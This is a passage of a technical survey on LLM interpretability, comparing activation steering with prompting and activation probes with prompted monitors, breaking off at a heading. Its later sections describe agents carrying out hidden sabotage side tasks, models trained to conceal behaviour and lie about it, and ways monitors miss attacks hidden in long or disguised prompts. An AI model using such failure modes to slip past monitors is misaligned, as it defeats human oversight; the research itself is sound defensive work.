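Many researchers avoid modifying the engine by generating text quickly with vLLM, then running the finished text through transformers to record the activations. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) did this with four open-weight models and found "small but significant differences in token probabilities" between the two programs, so the recorded activations were not exactly the ones that had produced the text.

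The differences come from rounding. In the usual 16-bit format, a program that adds 1 to 256 rounds 257 back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258. The order of additions affects the result, and engines choose different orders to save time. For example, *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) reports that vLLM combines the matrices for queries, keys and values into one operation, while the transformers library may apply them separately. The two programs may also use different attention kernels.

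*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared an engine with training software on the same Qwen3-8B weights and found differences large enough to change the most probable token at some positions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) completely removed the mismatch for this model with special kernels, which both programs must use, even though one program split the model across four GPUs and the other did not split it.

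The two-step method is probably good enough for most research on activations. The text is fixed before the second run, so a small difference between the two programs can't change the reply. The risk is greater for a probe that must make a decision about each request, because a score just below the threshold in one program could be just above it in the other. It is safest to train the probe on activations from the engine that will run it, or at least to compare its scores in both programs on a sample of texts.

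### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers can also use a model that somebody else has loaded. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service that Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Users write an experiment in NNsight on their own computer and run it on NDIF's GPUs.

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, NNsight turns the user's code into an *intervention graph*, a list of operations with the connections between them. A *getter* connection takes a value out of the model, and a *setter* puts one in. For the patching experiment with France and Italy, the graph would contain:

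- a getter that takes the vector at "France" after the chosen layer in the clean run
- a setter that puts this vector in the place of the one at "Italy" in the corrupted run
- a getter for the final logits
- an operation that subtracts the logit of "Rome" from that of "Paris" and marks the result for saving.

The graph can't contain a loop. An edit to layer 10, for example, can't use a value from layer 20 of the same run, because that value depends on the edit.

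NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which runs it with the model and returns only the saved values, in this experiment a single number. If the user instead downloaded the residual stream from all layers of Llama 3.1 70B for a 1,000-token prompt, they would have to transfer 1.3 GB. That would take about 22 seconds at 60 MB per second, the connection speed in one of the tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues.

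Many users share the same copy of a model, so one person's experiment must not affect another's. NDIF therefore accepts only operations on an approved list and blocks direct access to the weights. Users can imitate a change to the weights by editing the activations those weights produce.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with loading models on their own machine, using models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters and a batch of 32 prompts. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on their own machine but was negligible on NDIF, because the models were already in memory. Communicating with NDIF added a roughly constant delay to each experiment, and NDIF was faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more. This advantage is greatest for short experiments, because a researcher who keeps a model loaded all day loads it only once.

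They also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model's layers over many volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because Petals has to send hidden states to the user's computer for editing and then back.

According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service now runs on nodes with Nvidia H200 and A40 GPUs. NDIF's *Get Started* names several sizes of Llama 3.1 and some DeepSeek-R1 models, and refers users to a status page for the full list. Users must be affiliated with a US institution or have a collaborator who is. People who don't program can run experiments in a browser with a tool called Workbench.

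NDIF is a good option for someone who has no GPUs and wants to study one of the models NDIF hosts. It doesn't help with other models, including closed ones such as GPT-4 and Claude.

### Hardware for a model with a trillion parameters

The largest open-weight models now have about a trillion parameters, and the memory they need depends mainly on how many bits each weight takes. The table gives the minimum number of Nvidia GPUs, either 80 GB H100s or 141 GB H200s, needed to hold the weights alone.

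| Precision | Weights | 80 GB GPUs | 141 GB GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 2,000 GB | 25 | 15 |
| 8-bit | 1,000 GB | 13 | 8 |
| 4-bit | 500 GB | 7 | 4 |

In practice the number is higher, because the key-value cache also needs memory and data-centre machines usually come with four or eight GPUs. *vLLM-Lens* ran Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, on four machines with four H100s each. Sixteen H100s can't hold a trillion 16-bit weights, so the weights must have been stored at a lower precision. The test applied three lie-detection probes to 371 conversations and took less than four and a half minutes. Goodfire ran Kimi K2 Thinking on a single machine with eight GPUs.

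Reading and editing activations therefore probably requires 8 to 16 data-centre GPUs at reduced precision, or about 32 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each at 16 bits. Computing gradients would require considerably more memory, because the backward pass uses stored activations from every layer. It would also require different software, since serving engines only run the forward pass.

Few research groups own this much hardware, but renting it for a short time can be affordable. At 14,000 tokens per second, an eight-GPU machine takes about 60 hours to process Goodfire's 3 billion tokens, and ten such machines take about six. If each GPU rents for $3 an hour, the total is about $1,400. Writing software that keeps up with the engine and storing 33 TB of files may well be harder than paying for the GPUs.

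Some companies host open-weight models and charge by the token. Using such a service would avoid most of this work, but according to NDIF, ordinary commercial services give no access to internals. Goodfire, Yu and colleagues, Desai and colleagues, and the developers of vLLM-Lens all ran the engines themselves.

Size is one likely reason hosts don't offer activations as standard. A 500-token reply from Llama 3.3 70B is about 2 KB of text, while the residual stream for those tokens across all layers is about 655 MB. But the vector for one token at one layer is only 16 KB, and vLLM Hook can already capture hidden states on a running server, so a host could offer a limited version. For customers comparing hosts, the relevant feature is a setting that returns hidden states from a named layer of the chat model, rather than an embedding service.

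## Changing a model's behaviour: prompts compared with steering

Anyone can write a prompt that asks a model to mention baseball or to stop flattering its users. Someone with the weights can also *steer* the model, usually by adding a vector to its activations while it generates text. On published tests, prompting has usually been the better way to get a behaviour, although some recent steering methods reportedly do better. Steering also allows some experiments that can't be done with prompts.

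### Building a steering vector

The simplest method is *difference in means*:

1. Collect texts that contain the concept or behaviour and texts that don't.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the average activation of the second set from that of the first.
4. Divide the result by its length, so that only a direction remains.
5. Add a multiple of this direction to the activations at that layer while the model generates.
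6. Try several multiples and keep the one that gives the best text.

In symbols, with H⁺ and H⁻ for the two sets of activations:

v = mean(H⁺) − mean(H⁻)

w = v / |v|

h′ = h + α w

In a toy model with a width of 2, suppose two activations from texts about baseball are (4, 3) and (6, 5), and two from other texts are (1, 1) and (3, −1). The averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0), so their difference is v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives w = (0.6, 0.8). While writing a poem, the model computes the activation (1, 2). With α = 5, the hook changes this to (4, 6). With α = −5, it changes it to (−2, −2), which steers the model away from baseball.

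The dot product with w measures how far an activation lies along the baseball direction. At this layer, the first edit raises it by exactly the chosen amount, from 2.2 to 7.2, and doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to w. But the later layers compute their updates from a vector that the model might never produce by itself, and with a large α the text often becomes repetitive or incoherent.

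### Prompting and steering on AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on one task, which was to get a model to work a given concept into its answers. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features and used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they collected 72 responses containing it from GPT-4o-mini and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model. For prompting, they had a language model write an instruction for each concept and placed it before the user's request.

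Each method then answered ten general requests per concept. A language model acting as judge scored every answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept (C), whether it addressed the request (I) and whether it was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5, while a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept gets nothing. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on half of the requests, and reported the score on the other half.

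They also tested *detection*, which is whether a method can tell which texts contain a concept. To make this harder, they included texts that used a related word in another sense. For the concept of a pub, such a text could use "bar" to mean a metal bar. They measured detection with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

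In the table, the columns for the two models average over two layers each.

| Method | What it uses | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Steering, average | Detection, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | An instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Trained edits to activations at several layers | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | Small trained matrices added to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | not tested |
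| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained for steering and detection | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | One averaged direction | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | One published feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | The direction of a trained classifier | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

On the smaller model, LoReFT matched prompting and ReFT-r1 scored 0.14 behind it. On the larger model, prompting's score rose by half while the steering methods' scores barely changed, so ReFT-r1 fell 0.56 behind. The larger model is presumably better at following instructions, which helps prompting but not a method that adds a vector.

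Methods that used activations did slightly better than prompting at detection. The comparison is imperfect because the prompting method asked the judge model to read the text, while the other methods used the activations of a small Gemma model. The test may also have been fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. This is perhaps because GPT-4o-mini tends to use characteristic words when asked to include a concept.

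The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst methods for steering. Training a classifier finds a direction that separates two sets of texts, but it does not ensure that pushing the model along this direction will produce the concept. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues chose SAE features by how well they detected the concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

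### The case for sparse autoencoders

The low SAE scores led other researchers to ask whether the problem was the features themselves or how they were chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that promote it in the output, and reports that few do both. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score on Gemma-2-9B. At layer 20, the improved score was 90.7% of that of the best method that edits activations. If that method was ReFT-r1, as in AxBench, the SAE score was about 0.57, a little over half of prompting's score.

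Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead, using the tags from Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate strength for each feature. For several sites, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score in AxBench but stayed behind prompting. The prompting scores also rose with the new labels, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is simpler than many of Neuronpedia's descriptions. Some of the SAE improvement may have the same cause. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that on the concept score alone, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed, which easier concepts would not explain because both methods used the same labels.

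If the concept scores are similar but the overall scores differ, the difference must come mainly from relevance and fluency. This fits their description of feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They consider steering less useful in production than in research.

LoRA's score in AxBench is also a weak baseline. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 for the benchmark's 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, well above the 0.64 that Wu and colleagues reported. The difference suggests the original LoRA was poorly tuned, so matching its score shows little about how SAEs compare with good fine-tuning.

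Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that the prompting baseline may be unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out how well a feature captures a concept. But if the aim is only to get a model to talk about baseball, that training is a reason to use a prompt.

### Later methods that claim to beat prompting

Three newer methods have higher AxBench scores than prompting. The table gives their results at layer 20, with a separate score for concepts not in the training data.

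| Method | 2B, training concepts | 9B, training concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, new concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer (2025) | 0.742 | 1.091 | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| A-PSR (2026) | 0.871 | 1.120 | needs training per concept | needs training per concept |
| FLAS (2026) | 1.025 | 1.185 | 1.015 | 1.113 |

HyperSteer is a network that produces a steering vector from a description of a concept. It matched prompting on the concepts it was trained on but did clearly worse than prompting on new ones.

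A-PSR comes from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, who began by measuring what a prompt does to activations. They ran the same reply through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore computes a separate strength for each token:

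h′ = h + α · ReLU(h · u + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and u and b set its strength. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the edit does nothing at tokens where the expression in brackets is negative. A-PSR applies this edit at every layer, and training adjusts u, b and z until the activations resemble those the prompt produces, so A-PSR is in effect a compressed copy of the prompt. It scored higher on AxBench because its answers contained more of the concept, but on the 2B model they also became noticeably less relevant to the request.

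*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLAS, a method whose network takes a description of the concept as input and moves the activation in three steps, each computed from the result of the one before. FLAS beat prompting on new concepts by 0.25 on the 2B model but by only 0.022 on the 9B model. The smaller lead might be chance, since the 95% confidence interval around the 2B score is about ±0.046. FLAS also needs a lot of data. Jin and colleagues trained it on 16,000 concepts, and when they used 1,900, it still scored below prompting on the 2B model.

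AxBench only measures whether the answer is relevant and fluent, not whether the model has become worse at mathematics or easier to misuse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures such side effects for 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. It combines eleven side effects into one score, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. A score of 0.10 means that the eleven measures got worse by an average of 10% of their range.

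Compared with prompting, no activation steering method put more of the concept into the answers without also causing more side effects. At its best overall setting, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings of the eleven measures. In more than 99.8% of these, no method beat prompting on both concept and side effects. When they put nearly all the weight on a few measures, the figure was still 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model.

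A-PSR produces more of the concept than prompting but also does more damage, and a user could reasonably prefer it. The next table shows this trade-off for 50 concepts on the 2B model, with changes given in points on the 0-to-2 scales. The last column shows how much of the gain in the overall score remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Gain kept in other languages |
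| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 57% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The result for FLAS may be too low, because Yang and colleagues trained it on 500 concepts. This concern does not apply to A-PSR, which learns each concept separately.

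All these comparisons share some weaknesses. They use two small models from 2024, and the concepts come from SAE features, which *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises as often too fine-grained. The judge is also noisy. Yang and colleagues report that when five people rated answers in the AxBench study, the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the people's scores with each other (0.57). There is little evidence for larger models, but the improvement in prompting from 2B to 9B gives no reason to expect steering to catch up.

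### Adjusting the strength of a trait

A prompt can ask for "slightly" or "extremely" flattering answers, but the user can't set the strength as a number, as they can with a steering vector. *Persona vectors* are steering vectors for personality traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the persona vector method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language.

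For sycophancy, for example, the software generates five instructions that encourage flattery, five that discourage it and 20 training questions. The model answers each question ten times under each instruction, which gives 1,000 replies of each kind. A judge removes replies that are incoherent or ignore the instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. Adding a positive multiple of this vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and adding a negative multiple weakens it. Because the examples come from prompting, the method can only isolate traits that a prompt can bring out.

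*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested how well subtracting a persona vector during generation suppresses unwanted traits. The original models showed the traits in 4% to 34% of cases. Subtracting the vector brought this below 6% for every model, with coherence above 89%, except for hallucination in a Llama model, where coherence fell to 40% at the highest strength. The study also tested *preventative* steering, which adds the vector while a model is being fine-tuned on bad examples, so that training shifts the weights less towards the trait. This kept the text coherent but only partly prevented the trait. Each result comes from a single run.

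Strengthening a trait by steering reduces coherence more than prompting does. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, and compared methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. The table shows the average trait scores out of 100.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
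| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

At equal coherence, the standard persona vector was much weaker than a prompt, while A-PSR was slightly better than the prompt on the two Llama models and clearly better on Qwen. A-PSR also lets the user choose intermediate strengths, which is probably its main practical advantage over the prompt it copies.

Steering cannot turn every trait up and down smoothly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails to find a usable direction for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can work. It also reports that some pairs of traits interfere when combined, and concludes that steering does not work like a slider.

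### Testing a cause without giving an instruction

Steering can test whether a representation affects behaviour without changing the prompt. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does this with economic games such as the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another. The researchers build a persona vector, add a negative, zero or positive multiple of it at layer 20, and compare how much the model shares. If the amount rises steadily with the multiple, the vector's direction influences the decision. Telling the model to be generous would probably raise the amount too, but it wouldn't show which internal direction was responsible.

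The auditor from the sycophancy example could take the difference between activations for conservative and liberal users, then add it to conversations that don't mention politics. If the answers change as they do when users state their views, the model's representation of the user probably drives the change. The auditor also needs a control, because any sufficiently large edit may alter an answer. Yang and colleagues made a control vector by shuffling the texts between the two groups before taking the difference in means, so that the vector had no particular connection to the concept.

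A steering vector also adds no text to the conversation. A model can quote a prompt, refuse it or follow a later instruction that contradicts it, but it is much less likely to detect a vector. In Lindsey's injection experiments, even Claude Opus 4.1 failed to detect most of the injected concepts. Researchers can therefore change what a model represents without describing the change in a prompt, which is useful when an explicit request would itself affect the result.

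Steering can also reinforce an instruction already in the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this with instructions about format, such as how many sections an answer should have. The version of their method in the table edits a single layer.

| Model | Instructions followed, prompt alone | With steering added | Coherence, prompt alone | With steering added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
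| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Without the instruction in the prompt, the same steering method produced the requested format in only 66.1% of cases on Gemma-2-9B. One reason is that a single vector for "use several sections" doesn't encode how many sections to use, which the prompt specifies. Steering and prompting worked better together than either did alone, but these small models often fail to follow simple instructions, and a current frontier model would have less room to improve.

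### What steering costs

Stronger steering makes the text worse. For every steering method in AxBench, a larger multiple lowered the score for addressing the request. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose at first and then fell, so beyond a certain strength both scores fell.

Finding the right steering strength takes many trials. With 14 strengths and ten requests, AxBench generated 140 answers per concept for each steering method, or 70,000 for all 500 concepts at one layer. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths with 20 requests each, or 400 answers for a single feature. FLAS avoids this search by using one setting for all concepts, but it needs long training first. Prompts can need tuning too, but the AxBench prompts performed well without any.

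The side effects of steering are hard to predict from the concept being steered. At low strengths, some of the vectors Yang and colleagues tested slightly improved the model's score on a general-knowledge test, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, the persona vectors partly overlapped with the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Steering mostly made the models safer as a result, but sycophancy in Llama was an exception. Anyone who plans to deploy a steered model should therefore repeat its safety tests as well as check that the intended trait has changed.

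A prompt also adds computation, because the model has to process it with every request, but the amount is small. The AxBench-style prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) average 93 tokens, and they scored 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, almost the same as the original result.

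## Detecting a property: asking a model compared with reading its activations

Developers and auditors often need to flag texts with a certain property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a false answer from a model that can give the correct one. They can give each text to a language model and ask whether it has the property. If they run the model that processed the text, they can instead train a probe on its activations. In recent tests, good probes have come close to prompted models and sometimes beaten them, while using a tiny fraction of the compute. But probes are more likely to fail on text unlike their training data.

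### Building both detectors for one task

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared the two methods on messages to Llama 3.3 70B. The task was to detect *high-stakes* conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. A complaint about dangerous negligence on a construction site is high-stakes, but an argument about where to have dinner is not.

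To get labelled examples, they first had GPT-4o generate situations of both kinds and write messages for each in various languages, tones and lengths. GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. They also used a word-counting classifier to remove messages dominated by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial", because a probe could have learned those words instead of the stakes.

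For the prompted detector, they gave a model the conversation with an instruction to classify it, for example by replying "high" or "low". Models often refused, so the researchers did not generate a reply but compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

score = P("high") / (P("high") + P("low"))

Users of closed models that return no log-probabilities have to rely on the written answer. McKenzie and colleagues tried four prompt wordings and chose one for each model, because wording made a large difference, especially for small models.

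The simplest probe is a *linear probe*, which computes a probability from an activation h:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For Llama 3.3 70B, the vector w has 8,192 entries and b is a single number. Training adjusts both to reduce

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where y is 1 for a high-stakes message and 0 for any other. In a toy model with a width of 2, let w be (2, −1) and b be −1. The activation (2, 1) then has a raw score of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and a probability of 0.88. The activation (0, 1) has a raw score of −2 and a probability of 0.12.

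To choose a layer, McKenzie and colleagues divided their training data into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. They repeated this for many layers. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 of 80 and then slowly declined, so they used layer 31.

A message has one activation per token, so the probe also has to pool them. Suppose the four tokens of a message have raw scores of −2, −1, 6 and −1. The mean is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62. The maximum gives 0.998, and the last token alone gives 0.27, so the choice of pooling can decide whether the message counts as high-stakes. The best method on the development data was an *attention probe*, which learns two vectors, q and v:

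score = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), where the weights aₜ are the softmax of q · hₜ over all tokens

Here v measures how strongly a token suggests high stakes, and q determines how much that token counts. Averaging all tokens equally worked nearly as well, but using only the last token consistently worked poorly.

Finally, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. Researchers often set it so that the detector flags 1% of harmless texts (a *false-positive rate* of 1%) and then report the share of real cases it catches. Errors in this step are easy to miss. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a discrepancy in the threshold code released with an earlier study of lie-detecting probes. Correcting it lowered the probe's detection rate at 1% false positives from at least 96% to 73.2%.

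McKenzie and colleagues tested their detectors on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations with tool use, and kept two of the six out of development. GPT-4o labelled these datasets too, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. However, people who checked a sample of the labels mostly agreed with them.

### Head-to-head results

Across the six datasets, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. They performed comparably to prompted or fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but worse than prompted Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes messages, compared with 55% for the best language model. On the mental health dataset, one of the two held-out datasets, the probes did worse than nearly all the language models, and the researchers could not explain why.

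Training the probes on as few as 32 messages from the target datasets improved them considerably, and with more messages they overtook prompted Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra data, so it's unclear whether the probes or the fine-tuned models would gain more from it.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar comparison for a commercial product. The task was to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. All errors are combined into one score, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The last column of the table covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

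| Detector | Weighted error | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 33.87% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 2.64% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 41.76% |
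| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 6.18% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |

The selected probe matched Flash on short attacks and did better on long prompts, but it missed twice as many disguised attacks as Flash did. A developer who worries mainly about determined attackers would therefore prefer Flash, even though the overall errors are close. In Kramár and colleagues' results, another of their probes has an error of 2.50%, higher than that of Flash or Pro, although they write that it outperforms all the language models.

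*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results for probes, on AI agents with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The researchers gave each agent an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After every tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the agent's answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers to measure how suspicious the step was. They had trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations, most of them artificial. Half of the conversations contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false.

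On two sabotage benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best prompted monitors. The gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, one type of probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

The test did not use the best possible prompted monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues showed the monitors the agent's actions but withheld its chain of thought because future models may not reason legibly. They also tried Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but the providers' filters blocked too many requests for a fair comparison.

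Lies are harder to detect when a model has learned them in training. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, first prompted 31 open-weight models to lie, and all their detectors worked better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They scored the detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. Two probes and a classifier based on log-probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. A prompted judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose chains of thought revealed what they were hiding.

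Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their own probes on seven of these models and one they trained themselves. The AUROC was at least 90% for five of the eight, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last. Better training data may explain some of the improvement. The measures also differ. AUROC depends only on whether lies score higher than honest answers, while balanced accuracy also requires a threshold that works on new data.

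A much simpler method did about as well on these eight models. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This gave a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. Log-probabilities would have been enough for this test, although the probes were clearly better at catching sabotage.

Probes can also help when the available monitors share the model's bias. A prompted monitor with the same censorship as the model would probably accept its false answers to politically sensitive questions about China. Every probe detected such answers with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest of the Chinese models tested. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers from their text, so a monitor without that censorship can detect the false ones too.

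### The cost of checking a million messages

Suppose a company wants to check a million messages of 500 tokens each. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for every token. A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition per entry of the activation.

| Detector | Operations per token | Operations for 500 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 70B | 140 billion | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
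| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | 16 billion | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B's activations | 16,384 | 8 × 10¹² |

The probe needs about a million times fewer operations than the 8B model and more than eight million times fewer than the 70B model. Its calculations would take a few seconds on one data-centre GPU and cost less than a cent. If a provider charges $1 per million input tokens, checking the messages with a prompted model costs $500, plus the instructions and answers. A monitor that reasons costs far more. At $40 per million output tokens, Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $8,000 for the output alone if it wrote 200 tokens per message.

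The probe takes this little compute only if the company already runs Llama 3.3 70B to answer the messages. Running the model just to get the activations would take the same 7 × 10¹⁹ operations as the prompted version. A company that uses a closed model would have to run a separate open-weight model just to get activations, and the probe would show how that model processed the text, not what happened inside the closed one.

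A probe requires extra computation and work even when the model is already running. Recording activations slows the model by a few percent with good software, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' method also makes the model process an extra question after each step. Someone must also collect labels and train the probe. McKenzie and colleagues spent about $7,000 on computing for their whole project, including failed experiments and the language models they compared. Prompting a model to check 10,000 messages costs about $5 at $1 per million input tokens and requires no training, so a probe is worth building only for heavy or continuous use.

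### How probes fail

A probe can work well on short prompts and fail almost completely on long ones. In Google's tests, the mean linear probe, which averages scores across tokens, missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of those hidden in long prompts, whose average length was hundreds of thousands of tokens. If 100 attack tokens each score 10 and the 900,000 tokens of harmless code around them each score −1, the mean is about −0.999, almost the same as without the attack.

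Taking the maximum would catch this attack, but it also gives a harmless prompt 900,000 chances to cause a false alarm. One probe that used maxima flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the computing resources. Testing short and long texts separately reveals failures on long prompts that an overall average can hide.

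Probes may also respond to a topic or a word instead of the property. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency". It could also miss messages that used ethical language for unethical aims, such as "responsible money laundering", or that put a harmful request after a harmless one. Researchers can check for this by changing a single word or testing harmless texts on the same topic. Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.71% of harmless questions about computer security. Prompted Flash flagged fewer of the ordinary prompts (0.3%) but more of the security questions (14.09%).

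The same problem appears in software development. Klassert trained probes to predict whether a model's code was correct. The probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.90 on a set of programming problems but did worse on code from realistic software projects, so a developer who relied on the benchmark score would trust them too much.

When the property is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one message in 1,000 is high-stakes. Among a million messages, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues would flag 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and, at a 1% false-positive rate, 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only 4% of its flags would be correct. The best language model would detect 55% of the high-stakes messages at the same false-positive rate, and only 5% of its flags would be correct. In the researchers' test sets, half of the messages are high-stakes, so about 98% of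 the probe's flags would be correct.

At this base rate, the probe's false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.043%, with its detection rate unchanged, for half of its flags to be correct. Measuring a rate that low takes a lot of harmless text, because 10,000 harmless messages would produce only about four false alarms.

### A property that a probe can detect but the model does not use

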